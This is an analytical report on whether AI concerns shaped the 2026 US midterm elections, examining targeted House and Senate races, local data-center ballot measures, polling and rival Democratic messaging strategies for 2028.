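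The results of even a careful test can go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues reexamined experiments in which researchers had retested policy advertisements after six months, and found that the better ones still tended to do better. But the features that predicted success changed between 2018 and 2020. By 2028 there will be new candidates, AI will be far more capable, and a serious accident or a wave of job losses could change what voters want to hear. The group would be wise to spend only part of its money on finding messages in 2027 and keep enough to retest them once the parties have chosen their nominees.

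## Whether AI changed the 2026 results

Democrats won all six races in which Tomorrow Together had announced advertising. Van Orden, Ciscomani, Bresnahan and Barrett lost their House seats. Brown beat Husted in Ohio, and Hamilton beat Marshall in Kansas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1932.

Democrats were winning almost everywhere, which makes it hard to draw lessons from a group's perfect record. By 12 November they had taken 44 House seats and eight Senate seats from Republicans and lost only three House seats, according to Roll Call's *Key midterm election results* (2026), which follows AP's race calls. By early December they had gained nine Senate seats and won at least 260 of the 435 House seats.

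### The six races

The last column of the table shows how far the margin between the parties moved. If a Republican won a seat by 3 points and a Democrat then won it by 6, the margin moved 9 points.

| Race | 2026 result | Previous result for the seat | Movement toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's 3rd District | Rebecca Cooke by more than 6 points | Van Orden by nearly 3 (2024) | About 9 points |
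| Arizona's 6th District | JoAnna Mendoza by about 8, in a partial count | Ciscomani by 2.5 (2024) | 10 or 11 |
| Michigan's 7th District | William Lawrence by 3.3 | Barrett by 3.7 (2024) | 7 |
| Pennsylvania's 8th District | Paige Cognetti won | Bresnahan by 1.6 (2024) | More than 1.6 |
| Ohio Senate | Sherrod Brown won | JD Vance by 6.1 (2022) | More than 6.1 |
| Kansas Senate | Adam Hamilton won with 51.2% | Marshall by 11.4 (2020) | At least 13.8 |
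| All House races | Democrats by 14.2 | Republicans by 2.6 (2024) | 16.8 |

The Wisconsin margins come from The Badger Project's *Cooke flips western Wisconsin House seat on 3rd attempt* (2026). For Michigan, the state's count comes from Ellis's *Most expensive House race, most doors knocked* (2026), and the 2024 result comes from Akashic's *MI-07 — 2024 U.S. House election*. The Arizona lead comes from Singer's *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins CD6, unseating incumbent Juan Ciscomani* (2026). Singer reported it when AP called the race on 5 November, so the final margin may differ a little. AP's short report on Pennsylvania gave no margin.

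In the three House districts with a reported margin, the margin moved by 7 to 11 points, well below the national figure of almost 17. These figures are not evidence that voters in the targeted districts moved unusually far, but they do not show that the advertisements backfired either. The national vote is a rough comparison because it includes seats where only one major party ran a candidate and safe seats where the losing party had barely tried in 2024. In districts that were close both times, both parties had serious candidates and plenty of money in each election, which probably left less room for change.

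### Why six wins say little about the advertisements

The group picked races that Democrats had a good chance of winning anyway. If that chance was 90% in each race without any AI advertising, Democrats would win all six about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). At 80%, they would win all six about 26% of the time. Both figures treat the races as independent, but the same national mood helps a party in every race, which makes six wins more likely.

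Democrats also won many seats without the group's help. They made a net gain of 11 House seats in Wisconsin, Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, but Tomorrow Together had announced advertisements in only four of those districts. The other seven included Wisconsin's 1st District, where Republican congressman Bryan Steil had won by about 10 points in 2024. His district must have moved at least that far toward Democrats, probably slightly further than Van Orden's. In North Carolina, Democrats even beat Richard Hudson, who was running the House Republicans' national campaign committee, according to PBS News' *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect* (2026).

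The margins make it unlikely that the advertisements decided these races. About one voter in 60 would have had to switch sides to overturn Lawrence's 3.3-point lead, and at least one in 85 in Kansas. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that late campaign contact switches one voter in 800. At that rate the advertisements would have added a quarter of a point to Lawrence's lead, so he would almost certainly have won without them.

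### Comparing targeted and untargeted districts

A researcher could learn more by comparing the four House districts with similar ones where the group did not advertise. Each comparison district would have a Republican incumbent who had voted for the same bill, a similar result in 2024 and similar campaign spending. The researcher would calculate how far the margin moved in each district between 2024 and 2026, then subtract the average movement in the comparison districts from the average in the targeted ones. Because the national wave affected both sets of districts, the subtraction should remove most of it and leave an estimate of the advertisements' effect.

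Unfortunately, four districts are far too few. Even similar districts move by different amounts, because one has a scandal, another has an unusually good candidate and a third has just lost a factory. If those movements have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over four districts has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

4 / √4 = 2 points

Uncertainty about the comparison districts would add a little more. A researcher could confidently tell an effect from chance only if it were at least about 4 points, which is more than anyone should expect from a few weeks of advertising by a minor spender. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, the group would have needed to advertise in about 125 districts. A half-point effect would have required about 500 districts, more than the 435 in the House.

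Clean comparison districts would also be hard to find. Arizona's 1st District is in the same state as Ciscomani's, and Democrats took both from Republicans, but Guardrails Alliance had announced advertisements in the 1st against the Republican, Jay Feely. Comparing the two districts would therefore partly compare one AI campaign with another.

Comparing smaller areas might work better. If Tomorrow Together bought television time in only some of the markets that cover a district, a researcher could compare neighboring precincts across a market boundary. The group knows where its advertisements ran and could do this with official precinct results. It would still have to assume that, without the advertisements, the vote would have shifted by the same amount on both sides.

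All of this concerns the group's own advertisements. Even if the ads had no effect, AI could have mattered a good deal in 2026, because voters also heard about it through local disputes, the news and other campaigns.

### The local votes on data centers

The best evidence that voters cared comes from 41 local contests on measures affecting data centers, in which the side opposing development won 40. Mills (2026) reports in a Newsweek article, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that covered both data centers and other developments, so some may have been voting with the other developments in mind.

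These places are not a random sample of the country. A town usually votes on data centers because somebody wants to build one nearby, and opponents are more likely to force a vote where they expect to win. That could explain much of the success of the 27 restrictive measures. It is a poorer explanation for the failure of all 13 measures in favor of construction, because their sponsors presumably hoped they would pass.

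Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek webinar that Democrats and Republicans had voted similarly in places that restricted data centers. If so, many people must have voted on the same day to limit data centers in their own county and to elect Republicans, even though the Republican president wants many more data centers. For example, if 60% of a county's voters chose Republicans and 65% chose the limit, at least 25% must have done both, assuming everyone filled in the whole ballot.

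Some objections to data centers also had little to do with AI itself. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said people in his focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. Explaining that data centers keep GPS and Netflix running did little to persuade some participants, who said those services already worked fine.

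Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, was wary of treating the local votes as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment. He did not think banning data centers nationwide was a good idea.

### How the industry's candidates did

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she had called "Data Center Darline". In Montana, Aaron Flint lost a seat his party had held, although Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $590,428 supporting him.

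But the tally counts Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight. If voters were punishing candidates for taking the industry's side, the Republicans Public First supported should have done better than those Leading the Future supported, but the tally, as Stan reports it, does not separate the two groups. The simplest explanation for their results is that they ran in close races in a terrible year for Republicans. Leading the Future's overall record may look quite good because it put most of its general election money into safe seats, so that record would not show that its advertisements worked either.

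The national wave is a less convincing explanation for the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, the California Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported. He lost to a democratic socialist, so a mood against Trump's party did not obviously favor either of them. His race is therefore more interesting than Flint's or Feely's as evidence about AI, but it is only one race, and the candidates probably disagreed about many things besides technology.

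Some supporters of regulation use a broader measure. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an *In These Times* opinion article by two organizers from the progressive group Make the Road Action, reports that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost, as did six of the eight who received the most from its executives. But donors often give most to allies at risk of losing, so the top recipients could include many who were already likely to lose.

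### What drove people's votes

The strongest evidence that AI was not a decisive issue comes from post-election polling by Buchanan's firm, Cygnal. Only 1% of respondents said AI drove their vote, which put it last among the options. Mills does not give the number of respondents or the wording, and a Republican pollster might want to play down an issue that hurt his party. But the result fits the survey by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues earlier in the year.

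Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and AI ranked much higher on that question. Respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, which have been unpopular for decades.

Most of the winners in the group's House races campaigned mainly on subjects other than AI. Cooke ran on strengthening unions, the Affordable Care Act and Medicare, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Rebecca Cooke wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Mendoza relied heavily on her life story as a farmworkers' daughter and Marine drill instructor, according to Associated Press' *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins election to U.S. House* (2026). In Pennsylvania, Cognetti presented herself as a mayor who fought corruption, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Paige Cognetti wins election to U.S. House* (2026). These news items are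 very short, so they would not mention every campaign issue. But the political scientists whom The Badger Project interviewed at length about Cooke's win did not mention AI either. They pointed to Trump's approval rating of about 37%, her name recognition from two earlier campaigns, strong turnout in Democratic cities and a sense that Van Orden was too far to the right for the district.

A poll in Cognetti's district shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of one issue. Less than two weeks before the election, voters trusted her more than Bresnahan on data centers and AI, according to VoteWiser's *Candidates race to break with their parties in only debate*, a repost of a Philadelphia Inquirer article. But they also trusted her more on the cost of living, foreign wars and corruption, and Bresnahan led only on immigration, by 1 point. Cognetti's lead on AI may mostly have reflected her lead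 in the race.

### The case of Michigan's 7th District

Lawrence's victory is probably the strongest evidence that AI mattered in any of the six races. Companies proposed data centers in Lansing and Mason during the campaign, and a proposal for another in Delhi Township came up a week before the election. Ellis reports that Lawrence spoke at a crowded town meeting. Lawrence said that because he took no corporate technology money, he could respond to residents and make data centers a "cornerstone" of his campaign. The organizers who wrote for In These Times had talked with voters there, and they credit his win to his platform on AI accountability and the wider fight over data centers.

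Yet his district moved less than the Wisconsin and Arizona districts. After the election, Barrett said he had come closer to winning than any other Republican in a competitive district, despite facing more outside spending than any other Republican member of Congress. If data centers gave Lawrence a large advantage, something else must have offset much of it.

Two things may have hurt Lawrence. He had once called himself a democratic socialist, according to Associated Press' *Democrat William Lawrence wins election to U.S. House* (2026). This may have put off moderates in a district that Trump carried by only one point in 2024 (Cook Political Report, *Michigan MI-07 House*). Barrett's break with Trump over the war with Iran may also have helped Barrett. A weaker Democrat might have lost without the data center issue. Or the issue may have made little difference, and Lawrence may have won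 because of the Democratic wave.

In WJR's *From Organizer to Congressman* (2026), Lawrence described his mandate differently, saying voters had wanted change because of housing, health care, rising costs and economic security. He did not list data centers, though anyone who blames them for a higher electric bill could reasonably count them as part of rising costs.

### How AI can win ballot measures and rank last in polls

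Someone voting on a data center measure only has to decide whether she wants data centers in her area, but when she votes for a member of Congress, she has to weigh AI against abortion, taxes, Trump, the war and everything else that separates the candidates. A mild opinion is enough to decide her vote on the measure, while even a strong one may not change her vote for Congress. So a 40-to-1 record on local measures and a score of 1% in a national poll can both be accurate.

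Cygnal's 1% and the 56% of voters who called AI data centers a major factor in the exit polling don't measure how many votes changed. If the 1% voted four to one for Democrats instead of splitting evenly, AI added 0.6 points to the Democratic margin. If one in 50 of the 56% switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of data centers, that added about 2.2 points. Both examples are hypothetical, but they show how an issue that almost nobody names first could still decide a few close seats, though neither effect would explain a national movement of almost 17 points.

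AI can also affect votes through other issues. A parent who worries that AI will take her son's first job might tell a pollster that the economy drove her vote. Mamo, who worked on campaigns in Michigan and Texas, said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about one specific thing AI was doing. Younger union members in Michigan told him they were afraid for careers they had just begun.

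This argument is plausible but a bit too convenient for people who want AI to be important. Supporters of almost any cause can say that its effects are hidden in the cost of living. Pollsters could test it by asking people who named prices or jobs what they blamed, and counting how many mentioned AI or data centers unprompted.

Commentators nevertheless drew firm conclusions. Chow (2026) wrote in the TIME article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. The Make the Road Action organizers went further and blamed Bresnahan's defeat partly on his support for AI and data centers. They cite their group's canvassing in northeastern Pennsylvania, where more than 77% of the voters it surveyed were worried about the growth of data centers. The canvassers did not interview a random sample, and voters can worry about data centers without changing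 their vote for Congress.

People who favor lighter regulation can point to Cygnal's 1% figure and to Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. Abbott became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached and lost, while Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, made a similar shift and won. Party seems to explain those two results better than data centers do. Mamo thought the shifts showed that both governors felt public pressure, though he had not seen their internal polling.

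In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner (2026) separates AI's role in voters' decisions from the election's effect on AI policy debates. The distinction is useful because the new Democratic majorities can hold hearings and write AI bills whether or not the issue helped elect them, and politicians who believe it did may act on that belief even if they are wrong.

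Precinct results could settle part of the disagreement. In Michigan's 7th District, a researcher could check whether Lawrence improved more on the 2024 Democrat's results in Delhi Township, Mason and the parts of Lansing near a proposed data center site than in similar places without one. A large difference would be decent evidence that he won votes over data centers. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because people across the district had heard about the proposals and may have worried that their town would be next.

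## Competing advice on what Democrats should say

The midterms did not settle how Democrats should talk about AI. Some strategists want the party to attack technology executives, and others want it to warn openly about catastrophe. Still others would talk about jobs and electric bills, promote innovation, or say as little as possible. Candidates can combine most of these approaches in a long speech but not in a 30-second advertisement, so the research has to help them choose.

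### Attack technology executives and their allies

Flaherty argued for this in a New York Times essay in February 2026, seven months before he helped start Tomorrow Together. He wrote that the Democratic coalition already seemed too small to win a national election, and that AI now threatened the urban professionals who are one of its main groups. AlterNet quotes his description of a larger coalition, which would unite an unemployed 25-year-old software engineer in Tucson with an underemployed autoworker in Detroit. He argued that people who hear they have no say over their future will be angry, and that Democrats should direct that anger at Big Tech and the Republicans who enabled it.

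Ganapathy's "zero risk" claim was only about opposing technology executives, and voters who dislike those executives can still use their chatbots every day. He also told Politico that Republicans were on the wrong side of an "80-20 issue", according to Raw Story. That split is about right for some policies, such as independent safety standards, but it doesn't show how many votes the issue would change.

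Populists can also point to elections. The New Republic's *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?* argued that the November 2025 elections showed that anger at the AI industry was a winning issue. Heer (2025), in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, gives the main examples. Mikie Sherrill became governor of New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity rates, and Abigail Spanberger became governor of Virginia after promising to make data centers "pay their own way". In Georgia, Democrats took 60% of the vote against two Republican members of the state's utility commission. These campaigns were largely about the cost of power, so they are decent evidence for blaming companies for high bills but weaker evidence for making executives the villains.

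Some of the executives now say they want regulation, which is also awkward for Democrats. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for more government oversight in September. Vance said that such calls felt like a "Trojan horse", according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In 2028 he could combine this with his older argument that regulation protects big companies, and tell voters that Democrats' bills help the same executives their advertisements attack.

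Democrats would have an answer to that, but it takes longer to explain than the attack. During the webinar that Mills covered, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said the companies ask for rules but don't want them to do very much.

Flaherty noted in his essay that Americans' retirement savings increasingly depend on a handful of technology companies. He meant this as a reason for worry, but it also suggests another objection, because a voter with savings in those companies might not want a president who is fighting them.

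Researchers could test the populist advice by recording one script twice, with AI executives as the villains in one version and drug company executives in the other. If the AI version won clearly more votes, Flaherty would be right that there is something special about this issue. If the two did equally well, candidates could use whichever villain suited their state.

The "zero risk" claim needs a different test, because an average can hide losses. If a message wins over three voters in every 100 and drives away two, the average will show only a one-point gain. To detect the loss, the researchers would have to decide in advance which groups might object, such as technology workers and people with large investments, and recruit enough of them to measure it.

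### Warn openly about catastrophe

Shor gives the boldest advice, to use the "sci-fi register" he recommended in October. He told Politico then that AI had "graduated" from a niche issue to one ordinary people talk about. In Denver he said Democrats were watching "the birth of a new political issue" and called AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation, according to ABC News.

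Neither Raw Story nor the AP story gives figures for the spike in fears of catastrophe that he cites, but the news that autumn makes a spike plausible. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". X counted 176 million views of his post. At least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, responded within about a day with calls for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton 2026). Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "HOAX" and said he was the only guardrail AI needed, which gives any Democrat who wants a contrast with him a very clear one.

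The main published evidence on the other side comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages on 1,063 people in 2025. They found that concern about AI rose when messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. But concern is easier to change than a vote, and even if split into only two groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect an effect on votes only of at least 8 or 9 points. The study also predates Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face incident, which seems to have made catastrophe more believable to the people in Engagious' focus groups.

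Shor's own firm has published good results for messages about human decisions, scams and job losses, none of which requires voters to imagine human extinction. Shor may have seen unpublished tests of catastrophe messages. His point about being first would be hard to test, because a politician who spoke about the danger early might earn credit later, after an accident, and a survey taken right after people see the message can't measure that.

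A candidate who warns that AI could kill everyone also has to decide what to propose. Bernie Sanders called on AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they agreed. Only one answered directly, and none embraced the idea. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing it: "A pause is fine — but then what?" The candidates may have read the public correctly, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want AI development slowed but not stopped. But a candidate who gives the warning and then proposes an annual audit will sound as if she doesn't believe it.

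Engagious recommends a script that combines the warning with more ordinary concerns. It starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raises future catastrophes. It ends with specific safeguards. A randomized test could compare this script with one of the same length that stays on present problems. If the Engagious script won no extra votes, Democrats would have little electoral reason to raise future catastrophes. If it did win extra votes, and the gain persisted both after a Republican reply and in a second survey a month later, that would be good evidence for Shor's position.

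### Talk about work, prices and loss of control

Mamo said the voters he heard while advising campaigns were asking who would benefit from a fast-changing economy. Some of the young union members he met in Michigan worried about going into debt to train for jobs that AI would then take. Earlier in the year, he had said that candidates were also responding to parents' concerns about screen time and mental health, according to Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns*.

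National polling fits this account. In the AP-NORC survey, people were about as likely to want the government to prioritize protecting workers as to want AI kept under human control. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose worry comes from picturing self-driving trucks on his interstate around the clock rather than from any theory of superintelligence.

"Control" could be a useful word because it has two meanings. Safety researchers worry about humans losing control of AI systems, and the voters Mamo describes feel they have lost control of their own lives. A promise to keep people in charge would address both concerns. That may partly explain why Blue Rose's message about human decisions did so well, though the firm's results don't show why people liked it.

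Labor unions want candidates to offer more than slogans. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, leaders of its 65 member unions called for significant regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). But unions also see work for their members in building data centers, so a message that pleases a call center worker may annoy an electrician in the same federation.

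Republicans have a more hopeful story to tell about work. According to Stokel-Walker, Vance has compared AI's potential to another Industrial Revolution that could raise wages and create new industries. Vance also says AI "will never replace human beings". If unemployment is low in 2028, many voters may agree with him. A Democratic message about lost jobs depends more on the economy than a message about safety does, and nobody testing messages in 2027 will know how the economy will be doing in 2028.

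Such a message may not need to mention AI at all, since the Center for American Progress got good results with messages about electricity bills alone. Researchers could test this with two versions of a script about bills and shrinking job prospects, one with two added sentences blaming AI and the other with two neutral sentences. A clear advantage for the AI version would support Mamo's view that AI anxiety lies behind economic discontent. If both versions did equally well, candidates could leave AI out of their advertisements and still regulate it after they won.

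### Say little, or talk about innovation

*Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that strategists advised Democrats in the midterms not to antagonize pro-AI groups with more than $300 million to spend. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser who works at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, described a "chilling effect" on campaigns. He said a candidate gains little by attracting $20 million of hostile spending, and often "it is going to be easier to say nothing".

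This advice can make sense for a House candidate. If a hard line on AI would win her half a point but provoke advertisements that would lose her a full point, she would do better to keep quiet and vote for regulation once in office. Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, took the opposing view in The New Republic, saying that voters now recognize and resent attempts to buy elections. The industry ended up spending little in close races, so many candidates may have feared attacks that never came. Keeping quiet makes the least sense for a presidential nominee, because $20 million would be a small part of the spending in a national race.

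An ordinary message test cannot fairly compare talking about AI with staying silent, because the group that hears the AI message never sees the attack that might follow. A better test would show some people the message and then an industry-funded attack on the candidate, which need not mention AI. If these people supported her less than a placebo group that heard nothing about AI, silence would be the better choice wherever such an attack was likely.

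Democrats also have their own reasons not to fight the industry. Some of the party's biggest donors have given to pro-AI super PACs, according to Raw Story. Some Democrats also fear losing more support in Silicon Valley, which moved toward Trump in 2024. Heer thinks money is influencing congressional leaders. He notes that Josh Gottheimer, one of the Democrats House leader Hakeem Jeffries chose for an AI commission, owned more than $40 million in Microsoft stock. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reports that eleven advocacy groups complained to Jeffries about the commission's ties to technology companies. Ted Lieu, a California congressman who helps lead the commission, said its goal was a federal standard for AI and that the industry could be regulated either by 17 states or by Congress.

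The innovation wing has an economic case that does not depend on donors. It wants Democrats to embrace AI in order to beat China and bring in the jobs that come with data centers, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025). In July 2025, the New Democrat Coalition, a group of center-left House members, published a platform called "An Innovation Agenda". Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025) lists its main proposals:

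- tax credits for employers that retrain workers, along with more apprenticeships
- more federal research funding
- a "start-up visa" and easier immigration for highly skilled workers
- a refundable child tax credit

Sam Liccardo, the California congressman who led the coalition's technology group, called Trump's administration the most "anti-innovation" in American history because of its policies on immigration, tariffs and research. This argument lets Democrats attack Trump's technology policies without criticizing technology itself. A House Democratic staffer told Axios that the party would risk looking as one-sided as Republicans if it only condemned data centers.

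Early evidence suggests that voters respond poorly to technological optimism. Participants in the Engagious groups also heard an optimistic script, and they did not believe its claims about health, food and the economy or accept the idea of AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. But the script was used as the opposing case to a message for safety rules, and its claims were close to miraculous. The New Democrats' plans for apprenticeships are much easier to believe. CBS News found people optimistic about AI's scientific advances, so a modest message about medical research might do well. A fair test would use a script written by the innovation wing itself.

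Mamo's warning against a national ban on data centers belongs partly to this camp. But Stokel-Walker reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day, 42% of registered voters said limiting data center construction was very important or their most important issue. Limits can fall well short of a ban. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, sets conditions that developers must meet. In February, Axios described this approach as becoming the Democrats' playbook. A test could compare a ban with conditions in places that have a proposed site, places that have none and places that are competing for one. If conditions did nearly as well as a ban in places with a proposed site and much better in places competing for one, a national candidate would have no reason to promise a ban.

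### Do Democrats own the issue?

All this advice assumes that Republicans will leave the subject to Democrats. Flaherty attributes the Democrats' lead on AI to Trump, who cannot run again in 2028. If voters trust Democrats on AI mainly because they dislike Trump's position, a Republican nominee with a different position could erase that lead.

Several Republicans have already done so. DeSantis, whom many expect to run for president again, has been among the loudest advocates of state rules, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). In the midterms, Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and Stacy Garrity, who ran for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause. Humans First, a conservative group, is pressing Trump in the name of his supporters, although a source told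 Axios that the group had no influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

Trump has also shifted his position a little. In October 2026 he ordered data centers to supply their own power and pay local communities, which is much the same as what Democrats had been campaigning for. Democrats can question whether the order will work, but a test of a message about electric bills would exaggerate the message's effect if participants never heard about the order.

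Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, worried in August that Vance might become the first major candidate other than Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to support a data center moratorium. Democrats who endorsed one afterwards would look slow. Vance's record makes his support unlikely, since he has for years opposed what he considers excessive regulation. But he also distrusts large technology companies, and he could support local control over data centers while still opposing rules for AI models.

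Mills and Curi present evidence that Democrats are claiming the issue. The research firm Upswing analyzed nearly 30,000 posts on X from 21 possible Democratic candidates between January and mid-October, and found that mentions of technology had almost quadrupled. In press releases, only jobs and the economy came up more often than technology. Upswing did the analysis for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that favors regulation, and counted phone bans in schools as well as AI. The analysis also measures only how much Democrats talk about technology. On the question of trust, a September YouGov poll found that likely voters trusted Democrats more on AI, though Mills and Curi don't give the margin. An AP-NORC poll later that month found the parties nearly tied.

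The best test of ownership would vary the opponent. One group of voters would read about a Republican who shares Trump's position on AI, and another about a Republican who wants state AI laws and limits on data centers. Within each group, some voters would see the same Democratic message on AI and the rest would see a placebo. If the message worked only against the first Republican, Democrats would have an advantage over Trump's policy but could not count on keeping that advantage.

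### What the likely candidates have said

In the month after the midterms, the possible candidates added little to their positions. Beeton's guide, published three weeks after the election, relies mostly on what Democrats said in September. The table combines the guide with Colvin's report and the answers Axios collected in August.

| Possible Democratic candidate | On AI development | On data centers |
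|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Signed bills on independent audits; ordered faster work on oversight and "kill switches" | Did not answer Axios |
| JB Pritzker, governor of Illinois | Called for immediate action by the industry and Washington | Revoked tax breaks |
| Josh Shapiro, governor of Pennsylvania | Gave a speech on his state's steps against AI risk | His administration criticizes "irresponsible" projects |
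| Pete Buttigieg, former transportation secretary | Wants federal rules like those for nuclear power or aviation | Did not answer Axios |
| Mark Kelly, senator from Arizona | Called for legislation | None where communities don't want them |
| Ro Khanna, congressman from California | Wants a federal agency, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | Supports a pause in three states |
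| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, congresswoman from New York | Her chief of staff would not comment on a halt | Leads the House bill for a moratorium |

Other Democrats say similar things about safety. Jon Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, said a capable president would send inspectors into AI labs and lead the world toward a treaty. Because the candidates agree so much on oversight, they may try to distinguish themselves on data centers in the primaries. Several have changed their positions, so their opponents will be able to quote their earlier statements. Shapiro and Pritzker reversed themselves, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, signed a law in 2024 to make data centers easier to build, then set conditions for them in 2026.

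On the Republican side, Vance said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that he wanted to keep American leadership in AI, avoid excessive regulation, prevent ideological censorship and make sure workers benefit. His most notable reported action since the midterms, which Stokel-Walker mentions, is his role in Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November after pressure from Trump. Beeton cites reports that the administration worked to transfer advanced chips to parties that had supplied the Chinese military. Democrats may use these reports against any Republican who says that regulation would help China.

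### Can better wording make up for missing policy?

Asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears, Mamo conceded that he didn't think there was "a robust policy response set of answers yet". He mentioned job training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but admitted that such rules would be hard to enforce. An employer that cuts 200 jobs can usually give several reasons, and a regulator would have to prove that automation was the real one.

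In September 2025, Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* reported that Democrats were considering taxes and a trust fund and wanted to agree on details before the midterms. The following summer, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* argued that voters still had no idea what most Democrats would do. Axios had asked Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts what the party would do differently if it won Congress, even something small, and he said it would hold hearings. Democrats have now won Congress, and they would deserve the criticism if they spent two years perfecting how they talk about lost jobs without a plan to address them.

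Democrats have more to offer on safety. Trahan's revised bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI labs. But she also writes that Americans want to know whether they will still have their jobs in five years, which those evaluators could not tell them.

Defenders of the research can reply that learning what worries people is part of choosing a policy. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) describes a center-left group, the American Innovation Policy Forum, that planned listening sessions around the country to hear those worries. Bores, who is also trying to unite the party on AI policy, said in Gioino's *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (2026) that even the questions were "up for grabs". If Mamo is right that people want more control over their working lives, even a generous policy may disappoint them if it only pays them after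 a layoff.

Engagious provides a small example of research that can help with policy. People in its groups supported six specific measures, including incident reports and more local say over data centers, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A legislator could therefore propose those measures without first convincing anyone of the worst dangers. However, none of the six deals with jobs, so the research was most useful where someone had already written the policies.

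Flaherty's essay urges Democrats to ask who is in charge of AI and who benefits from it, and to tell voters their answers, which takes more than choosing the right words. Tomorrow Together could help by testing voters' support for a training program, a layoff rule and a tax on AI profits, telling them the cost of each and its opponents' best objection. Democrats would then know which proposal voters were most willing to pay for. They would still need labor economists, and probably a trial in one state, to learn whether that proposal gets laid-off programmers back to work.
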